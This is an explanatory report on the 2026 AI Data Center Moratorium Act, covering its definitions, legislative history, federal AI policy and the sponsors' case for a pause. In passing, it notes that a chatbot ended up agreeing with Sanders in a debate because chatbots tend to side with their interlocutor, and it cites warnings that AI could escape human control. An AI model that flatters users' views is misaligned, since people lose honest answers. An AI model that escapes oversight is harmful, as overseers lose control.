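# The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

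## AI data centers and federal AI policy in early 2026

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is a bill before the U.S. Congress that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, the sites where they train and run AI models. The halt would last until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains from AI, and data centers' effects on electricity bills, the environment and surrounding communities. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the halt. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, leads the bill in the Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads it in the House.

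As of December 2026, both versions of the bill are still in committee, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers, a group of current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to call for its passage, as the Iowa newspaper Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026).

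### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that people use over a network. Ordinary data centers store email, host websites and process payments. AI data centers train and run models such as those behind chatbots. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying and adding those numbers an enormous number of times. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary server's main processor. Google and Amazon also design their own chips for this work. Operators connect tens of thousands of these chips with very fast links so that they can work on one problem together.

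The chips sit in racks, cabinets roughly the size of a large refrigerator. A rack draws around 10 kilowatts (kW) of power in a general-purpose data center and around 60 kW in an AI data center, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans can cool a 10 kW rack, but at 60 kW operators tend to pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips or submerge the hardware in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez use rack density and liquid cooling, together with a size test of 20 megawatts (MW), to define what their bill would stop.

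The industry usually measures data centers in megawatts because power is often harder to get than land or buildings. One megawatt, or 1,000 kW, can run about sixteen AI racks, not counting cooling. An average American home draws about 1.2 kW averaged over a year, so a megawatt is also the average use of about 800 homes. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported for the Associated Press that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. That is about 120 MW. Figures for planned sites usually give the most power a site could draw, but actual use is lower because data centers seldom run at full capacity.

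A large data center needs its own substation and a link to the high-voltage network, because the lines that serve a neighborhood cannot carry enough power. The utility must first work out whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra demand, and often it has to build more. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it never passes through the utility's meter. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, cleared the way for data centers to connect directly to power plants.

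AI data centers are used for either training or inference. Training creates a model by processing a huge body of data and gradually adjusting the model's numbers over weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or sets an AI agent to work. Inference continues after a training run ends, and it grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks for. Much of the same hardware can do either job, and an operator can switch a hall from one to the other. The bill covers sites used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, so it would block new capacity both for serving existing models and for building stronger ones.

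### The size of the build-out

Large technology companies are estimated to spend about $650 billion on AI data centers in 2026. Some individual projects are now many times larger than the "typical" 120 MW site.

| Project | Company | Planned power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon, for the AI developer Anthropic | 2,200 MW | Seven of about 30 planned buildings in place by October 2025 |
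| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 5,000 MW | Under construction in March 2026 |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | Built at a retired power station | about 4,400 MW | Under construction in 2025 |

These three projects total 11,600 MW, which at full power would match the average electricity use of more than nine million homes. Meta has another site, Prometheus, in Ohio, with a capacity of 1,000 MW. OpenAI's Stargate program, a partnership with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank, had six American sites built or proposed by September 2025. The boom extends beyond a few giants. In December 2025 one building-materials company, CRH, was working on more than 100 data centers in the United States.

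Headlines often fail to distinguish data centers' working capacity from their planned capacity, which can be much larger. Rainier's 2,200 MW is the planned capacity of the finished campus, but less than a quarter of its buildings stood in October 2025. Some planned sites will never open. By July 2026, local resistance alone had blocked projects worth around $130 billion. The difference matters for the bill because a moratorium would apply to everything unfinished but not to sites already running. At a campus like Rainier, the unfinished part could be most of the project.

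AI data centers have taken about 70 percent of the world's computer memory output for the 2026 fiscal year. The resulting shortage has raised the price of nearly every kind of memory.

### Two bills, three months apart

Only a senator can introduce a bill in the Senate, and only a representative can introduce one in the House, so members who want both chambers to start work at once file matching texts, known as companion bills. Each bill has its own number, committees and list of supporters. A proposal becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Because companion bills are legally separate, if the Senate passed its version, the House would still have to vote, and one chamber would have to take up the other's bill before anything could go to the president.

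Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill-tracking service LegiScan lists no later action (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to the U.S. Congress record of the House bill. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the Committee on Foreign Affairs, because the latter handles export controls.

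The proposal existed only as a Senate bill for its first three months, though many accounts mistakenly date both bills to March. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, gives the House bill's date of introduction as "today", June 24. On the morning of March 25, Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) reported that the pair would introduce legislation that day. Truthout ran the headline *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers* (2026), and Daly also described both of them as introducing it. The joint release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), instead describes them as announcing the legislation.

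The delay changed almost nothing in the wording. The House text that Ocasio-Cortez posted, with a drafting stamp of June 4, has the same operative sections and findings as the Senate bill. Both versions put Elon Musk's fortune at $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction", although that figure is very unlikely to have been exact on both dates, which were three months apart. For practical purposes, an analysis of one bill's clauses applies to the other.

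### Federal policy when the sponsors announced the bill

In March 2026 the United States had no comprehensive AI law. Congress had passed narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. States could still pass their own AI laws, and the president could set policy by executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot create a statute.

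President Donald Trump had already used that power to speed up construction through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which he signed on July 23, 2025. The order mainly covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work, five times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Projects can also qualify if they have $500 million in committed investment, serve a national security purpose, or are designated by a cabinet secretary. It applies to factories and power equipment that supply data centers as well.

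For these projects Trump ordered several kinds of help:

- The Commerce Department was to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.
- Agencies were to look for exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that makes the government study the environmental effects of its major actions. They were also to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger that law.
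- The Environmental Protection Agency was to help speed up permits, if need be by changing its rules under the clean air and clean water laws.
- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments were to make federal land available, including sites on military bases.

The order covers only federal permits, money and land. A data center on private land still needs local zoning approval and, in most cases, a connection from a state-regulated utility. The White House and the bill's sponsors take opposite positions on subsidies. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would not let construction resume until the law barred government subsidies for new AI data centers.

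On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to limit state regulation of AI. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and acknowledged that none yet existed. In the meantime, he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order did not itself invalidate any state law, but it directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

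Section 8(b) of the order bars the advisers from proposing to override state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. This exception limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress, and the sections on lawsuits and funding contain no matching exception. The order does not define "State AI law", so it is unclear whether a state's pause on data center construction would count as one.

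In March 2026 the White House addressed electricity prices, the main reason the public had turned against data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centers need and to pay for the new lines and equipment that deliver it. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump presented this as a guarantee that data centers would not raise household bills. He also said the companies "need some PR help". According to Daly, Sanders responded that voters need more than voluntary assurances.

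The draft for Congress, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on March 20, five days before the sponsors' announcement. It is a short list of recommendations with no legal force. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes it as a direct follow-up to the December order and a step beyond earlier White House AI documents because it asks Congress to act. Two of the recommendations concern data centers. One is that Congress ensure residential customers do not pay more for electricity because of them, and the other is that it streamline federal permits so that developers can more easily build or buy power on site.

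The White House framework would bar states from regulating AI development and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It would leave states their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their rules for their own use of AI, and their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes. A state could still refuse a site for a data center, but it could not regulate how a company develops models inside one. Truthout summed up the framework as a call to prohibit state regulation of AI, which is close to right about AI development but too broad on other points.

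In its framework, the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and to rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, and their bill would halt data center construction until Congress makes that the law.

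## The sponsors' argument for a pause

### From a video to a bill

Sanders first called for a national moratorium on December 16, 2025, in a short video on social media. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) described him as probably the first member of Congress to do so. That month more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, had asked Congress for a moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate, Noor reported in the Guardian article *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders instead asked who was pushing AI and what it would do to the working class, and he worried about children who get their emotional support from chatbots, according to Tom's Hardware. Davidson noted that he did not mention the climate. Sanders objected to how companies were developing AI and proposed to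 stop them by halting data center construction.

In February 2026 Sanders took the proposal to California and spent several days meeting technology executives he declined to name. He also helped launch a campaign for a one-time 5 percent tax on Californians worth more than $1 billion. On February 20 he spoke at Stanford University with Representative Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley. Sanders told the students that Congress and the public had no idea how fast the change was coming and that the country had to "slow this thing down", as Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*.

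Khanna shared the stage and agreed with most of the diagnosis, but he wanted to "steer" AI and would not back a moratorium. The version of his remarks published with Fox News sets out seven principles (Khanna, 2026). Companies would have to bargain with their workers over AI, and human drivers would stay in self-driving trucks. A tax on business use of AI that displaces labor would help pay for a public jobs program. Outside auditors would have to check advanced models, under a federal agency with powers like those of nuclear and aviation regulators. Data center construction could continue, but owners would pay their full electricity costs, use renewable energy and water-saving cooling, and give local schools and libraries some of their computing capacity.

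Much of this overlaps with what the bill would require before construction could resume. The two men disagreed mainly about whether companies should keep building while Congress worked on the rules. Khanna offered Singapore as a model for data centers, although Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with efficiency requirements. He still opposed a moratorium after the bill came out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI*. By August he supported a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, telling Axios for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) that companies had forced data centers on communities there.

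Three days after the Stanford event, the mayor of Denver announced a local moratorium, and Sanders used the news to restate his case. In his office's statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he said people had seen his idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite" only months earlier. He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, but said these were not the only reasons for a moratorium. On February 25 he gave the fullest version of the argument in a Senate speech and said he would soon introduce a bill. The weekend before the announcement, he posted a video of himself debating the issue with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which ended up agreeing with him, PC Gamer reported. Its agreement adds little support to his case, since chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to.

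### The March 25 press conference

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill at the Capitol on March 25. Sanders said he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for changes already under way. He also worried about lonely teenagers befriending chatbots, lost privacy, convincing fake images of politicians, and scientists' warnings that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Ocasio-Cortez said AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs in the United States the year before. She called the story of AI "a story of corruption", in which companies pay for lobbying to keep politicians from acting. She also cited the internet as a warning, saying the government had failed to regulate it as it grew, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026).

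Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez present the halt as temporary, but at least some of their allies would be content with a permanent one. Food & Water Watch welcomed the bill, and Mitch Jones, one of its managing directors, told Noor that it was still an open question whether the industry could ever operate safely enough.

The sponsors back the same text but stress different parts of it. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he talks about the economy, democracy and the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez starts with things that have already happened: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) working with AI companies to surveil Americans, people using AI to make sexually explicit fakes of women and children, and data centers raising electric bills. She repeated that statement word for word when she introduced the House bill in June. The June release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria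 Ocasio-Cortez also words the safety condition slightly differently, with "long-term economic and social stability" in place of "the future of humanity" in Sanders's release. The U.S. Congress text of the House bill keeps Sanders's phrase, so the difference is only in presentation. Ocasio-Cortez also calls the harm from AI "existential".

The difference between the two sponsors' positions had grown by August, when Sanders was asking AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, Mike Casca, pointed out to Axios that she leads the moratorium bill in the House, but declined to comment on halting the technology itself.

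Ocasio-Cortez's case rests on harms that have already happened, which makes it easier to defend, but much of it has little to do with construction. ICE's software and deepfake apps run on existing servers and would keep running if building stopped. Of the harms she cites, only higher electric bills depend directly on new data centers. She also blames all of these harms on the absence of federal law, which is an overstatement because Congress had outlawed publishing sexual deepfakes in 2025. The harms Sanders fears most are predictions, but they are tied more closely to construction, because companies need new data centers to make AI more powerful and more widely used.

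### The argument step by step

Sanders first argues that AI is moving too fast for Congress to keep up. His Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), cited the research group METR, which measures AI progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can finish. At the time, that length was doubling about every seven months. Sanders also cited the roughly $670 billion that four companies were spending on data centers in 2026. He then quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and mistakenly got "100 times the impact". Ten times the change in a tenth of the time means a hundred times as much change per year, but the total is still ten times as large. The yearly rate is the relevant figure for his argument about Congress.

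Second, Sanders objected to who makes the decisions about AI. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel as the people driving AI forward, and argued that they invest in it to become richer and more powerful. Nobody elected them to make choices that affect everyone else's work and safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, partly agrees. He has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, being in charge of the technology's future, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

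Sanders said a moratorium would give the public time to work out how AI could benefit workers, how to make it safe, and how to protect the environment and electricity bills. He said it would also give other countries time to cooperate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the bill as an attempt to link data centers, the most visible form AI takes in many communities, with the technology itself. The argument for a pause depends on whether building fewer data centers would slow AI down.

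The last step of the argument comes more from the bill's design than from the speeches. Construction now continues if Congress does nothing, so a company that dislikes regulation can lobby for delay. The bill would keep construction frozen until Congress acted, so companies with half-finished campuses would want it to pass the laws that end the halt, or at least to pass something. On this reading, the moratorium is a bargaining tool as well as a way to gain time, and it answers Ocasio-Cortez's complaint that corporate money pays for inaction.

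*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) quotes a video in which Sanders says that Congress "hasn't a clue" how to respond to AI. Yet the same Congress would have to pass the moratorium, over the industry's opposition, before the moratorium could push it to act. A majority willing to do that could probably pass some AI rules directly. The best answer is that stopping is simpler than regulating. Members who cannot agree on how to test a model or share its profits might still agree to stop building for now. But the same disagreements would make it hard for them to agree on how to start again, a worry that Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, raised when he told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

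### The evidence in the bill's findings

Section 2 of the bill consists of findings, which are statements meant to show why Congress should act. Findings impose no requirements, though judges sometimes use them to interpret the rest of a law. In the U.S. Congress text, the first half of the list has ten entries, under the heading of experts and industry leaders who have warned of "catastrophic consequences".

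Six of the ten entries are about jobs. Musk says AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expects most white-collar work to be automated within 12 to 18 months. In the only entry with odds of human extinction, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Only one entry is about a data center, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana.

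Some of these entries fit the heading badly. Hassabis's line about the Industrial Revolution is about size and speed, and could have been a boast. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January, he said he expected AI to disrupt some jobs over the next five years or so but also to create new and more valuable ones. The sponsors say Ellison predicted a "surveillance state", but that phrase is their own. They quote him as saying that citizens will behave well because "we're constantly recording and reporting everything".

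Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years holds up better. When asked about it in Davos, he stood by the timetable. He said workers had adapted to earlier waves of automation, but he feared this one would move too fast for them.

Sanders treats executives' predictions as admissions, though he allowed in his speech that they might be exaggerating. They have a reason to, because an AI that can replace most workers is worth more to investors than one that cannot. Hinton's warning does not have this problem, since he left Google in 2023, partly so that he could speak freely about the risks. But it is still one man's estimate, and nobody can check it against past cases.

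The second half of the findings matters more for the bill, because it claims that experts and AI companies' own leaders have asked for regulation and "reasonable pauses". Set beside the bill, their requests look like this:

| Source | What they asked for | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with a government moratorium if they would not agree |
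| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2023 | Coordination on superintelligence, and global regulation | The leading developers |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Said he would slow AI and robotics down if he could | Not specified |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | A pause in AI development | Other countries and companies too |
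| Dario Amodei, 2026 | A slowdown in AI development | Other countries too |
| The bill | No building or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes certain laws | The United States |

More than 1,000 people signed the 2023 letter, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The labs did not pause, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Hinton and Bengio both backed the 2025 statement, which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task. The letter and the statement are the closest precedents in the findings, and both would restrict the development of certain very capable systems. As the sponsors quote them, neither proposes a halt to data centers, which also serve the people who use existing models. Altman's entry does not mention a pause.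 The findings therefore show that many informed people want rules and that some want a slowdown, but not that any of them chose the method in the bill.

### Pausing alone

The sponsors do record that Hassabis and Amodei would slow down only if others did. The original interviews make that condition look stricter.

The bill's paraphrase of Hassabis is fair. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him in Davos whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He then described his old hope that developers would work together scientifically as human-level AI drew near.

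Amodei's words come from a New York Times podcast in February. The host proposed a five-year slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying to do that", even if his own company had to slow down. StationLM's transcript, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, shows that he also said both sides would have to be able to enforce and verify the deal. He warned that China could easily say AI is dangerous without giving up much, and said an earlier American approach had drawn little interest. The sponsors kept his condition that others slow down too, but left out his requirement for verification.

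Amodei disagrees with the sponsors about a pause by the United States alone. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down was "absolutely correct". In Davos, when his interviewer suggested that he could just slow down, he said he could not, because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Developers do sometimes pause without waiting for their rivals. In August 2026 Altman said OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training. But a company can end such a pause whenever it likes, while the bill would leave that decision to Congress.

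Part of Sanders's reply is to reject the race. In his February speech he said that a contest with China to wipe out jobs, or to create a catastrophic AI, was "not a race anyone should win". If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, this is a good answer to the argument that America must build powerful AI first. It does not help if China builds that AI anyway, and it does not address Amodei's other fear, that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to dominate other countries.

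The other part of the reply is the export ban, which the sponsors' March release says would stop the global race by keeping American AI hardware from countries without comparable safeguards. Amodei partly agrees. He said in Davos that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out. He sees the chip ban as a way for American companies to keep a lead that would let them slow down safely. Under the bill, however, the United States would stop expanding its own capacity the day the export ban began.

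Sanders also wants cooperation, and in April he held a panel with Chinese scientists. An American construction halt might help him make that case abroad, because it would be expensive and visible, and so hard to dismiss as insincere. But the bill requires nothing in return. The halt would begin whatever China did and end when Congress passed the required laws, even if China had never slowed down.

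## Which buildings and which work the bill would stop

The moratorium would apply to "artificial intelligence data centers", as defined in section 3(a). The definition covers some sites that never run AI and excludes some very large ones. A site must count as one facility under one owner and meet a test based on either its use or its equipment. Section 3 has the same wording in the House and Senate versions.

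### One site under one owner

Under the bill, an AI data center consists of "all the buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items, such as server racks" on a single site, or on sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". The same company must own or operate them, and companies under common control count as one company. Without these rules, a developer could avoid the moratorium by splitting a 100 MW campus into six buildings of less than 20 MW each and putting each one in a separate shell company.

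The phrase "otherwise connected" might refer to sites that share a road or power line, but it might also refer to campuses hundreds of miles apart that are linked by fiber-optic cable. Under the second reading, nearly everything a big cloud company owns would be a single AI data center. A judge would probably read the phrase alongside "contiguous" and "adjacent" and limit it to neighboring sites.

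In a colocation data center, a landlord owns the building and the power equipment, and tenants bring their own servers. The bill includes "multi-occupant" facilities, so having several tenants does not exempt a landlord. But it does not specify whether a tenant's servers count as part of the landlord's facility. If they do, one tenant running AI could put the whole building under the moratorium.

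### The test of use

A site meets the use test if it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The test has no minimum size. The sponsors do not define "at scale" or "artificial intelligence models", so it is unclear whether a bank's fraud-detection software would count. People in the industry use "at scale" loosely, for anything from a chatbot with millions of users to an assistant for one company's staff. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it measured scale by users, chips or computing power. Trump avoided this problem in his permitting order by setting a minimum of 100 MW.

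The word "used" fits existing buildings better than planned ones, which are not yet in use. A court would almost certainly consider how the developer intends to use a planned building, because otherwise a ban on building new AI data centers would have no effect. It would still be unclear how the bill applies to a developer who puts up a small, general-purpose building and says future tenants will decide what to run there.

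### The test of equipment

A site can also meet the definition through an equipment test, whether or not it is used for AI. It qualifies if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and its owner has designed or equipped it either to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or to cool individual hardware components with liquid.

Twenty kilowatts is far more than an ordinary rack draws. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked data center operators how much power their most typical rack draws. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW, and the average was just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW excluding a few very dense sites. Donnellan and colleagues expect most new racks of ordinary servers to settle at around 10 kW.

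Current AI systems draw many times more. According to AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers*, a rack of the chip designer NVIDIA's GB200 system needs about 120 kW, and its successor, the GB300, needs 132 to 140 kW. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's product page, gives a cooling system sized for 227 kW per rack. At these densities, 20 MW does not fill much floor space:

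| Type of rack | Power per rack | Racks that 20 MW can run |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest rack in the worldwide survey | 4–5 kW | 4,000–5,000 |
| The bill's threshold | 20 kW | 1,000 |
| Typical AI data center | about 60 kW | about 330 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | about 120 kW | about 170 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 132–140 kW | about 145–150 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | up to 227 kW | about 88 |

These counts leave no power for cooling or other equipment, so real sites hold fewer racks. Supermicro sells Vera Rubin in units of 1,152 GPUs, which fill 16 racks and need 5 MW. Four units, or 64 racks, would need 20 MW.

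Because the bill says "a single server rack," one dense rack is enough, on a literal reading, for a site to meet the density threshold. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), drawn from the same worldwide survey, reports that the typical rack is 20 kW or more at only 11 percent of facilities, but that 39 percent have at least one rack that dense. Many of those facilities are too small to reach 20 MW. For the larger ones, whether the moratorium applies could depend on whether the threshold is applied to the typical rack or to any single rack.

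The liquid-cooling half of the test covers data centers that cool chips with liquid-cooled plates or by submersion. It does not cover the many that use chilled water only to cool room air, because that water never reaches individual components.

It is less certain whether the threshold applies to a whole facility's power load or only to its computing hardware, but "total peak power load" most naturally means the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing hardware at peak. If the whole facility counts, a site with only 14 to 17 MW of computing hardware could reach the threshold.

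Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes the definition as too broad. AI made up about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and ordinary corporate sites can have the features that the sponsors treat as signs of AI. Survey evidence supports this criticism. When Donnellan and colleagues asked operators what drove their densest racks, 59 percent named business software such as databases, 21 percent named training generative AI, and 21 percent named running it. Scientific computing and AI training become the leading uses only above 50 kW. A 50 kW threshold would therefore have singled out AI much better than 20 kW does, and it would still have covered all the NVIDIA systems in the table.

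Ordinary sites may also come to meet the definition as their hardware improves, because the bill sets a fixed threshold and the moratorium has no end date. The data center association AFCOM found an average rack density of 16 kW in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026, as reported in Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?*. That is more than twice the average in the other survey, probably because the surveys covered different operators, but density is rising in both.

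MultiState (2025) told lawmakers that liquid cooling uses far less water than cooling by evaporation. But if a company installed it to save water at a large, ordinary data center, the bill would classify that site as an AI data center.

An equipment test is still useful because inspectors cannot tell from the outside what software a building will run, and its owner may not know either. Inspectors can check its power supply and cooling from plans and permits before it opens. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a database compiled from such records and satellite images, does not label campuses as AI or non-AI, because most new ones can serve both purposes. If the test were based only on use, developers would have an incentive to call everything a cloud data center until the moratorium ended. The equipment test would keep them from avoiding the moratorium this way, but it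 would also stop some projects that have nothing to do with AI.

### Why "20 megawatts" is the wrong summary

Many accounts reduce the bill's scope to one threshold, 20 MW. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, describes a halt on data centers with a power demand of 20 MW or more. Oladimeji (2026), writing for a data center trade site, says the bill applies to AI facilities above 20 MW.

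Both descriptions leave out the smaller sites that run AI at scale, which the use test covers at any size. The law firm's version also includes large data centers with no AI, no dense racks and no liquid cooling, which the bill would not cover. It accurately describes a different proposal discussed in the same briefing, New York's Senate Bill 9144. That bill would stop agencies from issuing permits for any data center able to use 20 MW.

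### What would have to stop

Under section 3(b), work to build or upgrade any AI data center, new or existing, "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law. The word "proceed" means the bill would also stop work already under way, whatever stage it had reached and whatever permits the developer held. A ban on new permits, like New York's, would let developers who already had permits continue.

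The bill makes no exceptions. Hospitals, universities and the military would all have to stop work on the data centers it covers, as would developers on the federal land that Trump opened to them. It has no hardship waiver and no grace period for making a half-built structure safe. Lawmakers elsewhere have fought over exceptions, and in Maine a project already under way became part of the dispute over a state moratorium. The bill also sets no specific penalty for anyone who keeps building.

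The bill does not define "upgrading" either. The sponsors' own summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the halt as covering the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects", but the bill covers "new or existing" ones. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted the summary's sentence as the legislative text, so its readers would not have learned that the ban also covers data centers already in operation. The bill's title and the heading of section 3 also mention only new data centers, but a heading cannot override clear words in the section beneath it.

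### Five cases

A 12 MW site that serves a chatbot is probably covered, but a court would have to settle it. The site is too small for the equipment test, however dense its racks are, so coverage depends on the use test. With the newest hardware, 12 MW could power more than 2,700 GPUs, and a public chatbot running on that many would be "at scale" in any ordinary sense. The owner might argue that the 20 MW figure in the equipment test shows what Congress meant by scale, but courts usually assume that Congress acted deliberately when it put a number in one test and left it out of the other. The outcome would be harder to predict for a chatbot that only one company's employees use.

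The owner of a 60 MW cloud data center with air cooling, low-density racks and no AI could keep building. The site is three times the size limit but has neither of the technical features. Wiring one rack for 20 kW or letting a tenant run AI at scale would bring it under the definition. It is unclear how the ban would apply to converting such a site. The building is not an AI data center before the conversion, so the work is not an upgrade to one. A court would probably treat the conversion as construction of a new AI data center, since developers could otherwise build ordinary data centers and convert them later.

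The bill would also clearly stop work on a 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer for scientific research, even if nobody ever ran an AI model on it. Exceeding 20 MW and using liquid cooling are enough to meet the equipment test. The sponsors could not easily fix this with a different technical marker, because scientific computing and AI increasingly use the same hardware. NVIDIA markets one liquid-cooled version of Vera Rubin for both scientific simulation and AI. An exemption for research would have to depend on what the owner does with the machine. The Department of Energy, which the bill would require to publish quarterly reports on AI data centers, runs some of the country's largest supercomputers at its laboratories.

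The hardest case is a company that puts new chips in an existing data hall. This could arguably count as an upgrade because the bill's definition of an AI data center includes its "equipment" and "server racks", so replacing the racks with better ones would upgrade the data center in the ordinary sense of the word.

The conditions that would apply once the moratorium ended suggest that the sponsors had construction work in mind. Every data center "built or upgraded" after that date would need local approval and union jobs under project labor agreements, which are contracts that set the terms of work for a construction project. Those requirements make much less sense for a technician installing a server in a rack than for a new building or cooling plant.

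The bill's text leaves unclear whether replacing a server counts as an upgrade. About a third of the operators that Uptime Institute surveyed replace their servers every three years or sooner. If each replacement is an upgrade, computing power at existing sites would stop growing, then shrink as machines wore out, unless owners could find identical spares. If replacements are allowed, computing power could keep growing fast. According to AlgeriaTech, NVIDIA puts the GB300's training performance at about twice the GB200's, for roughly 10 to 17 percent more power. A company could therefore nearly double a hall's training performance without new construction.

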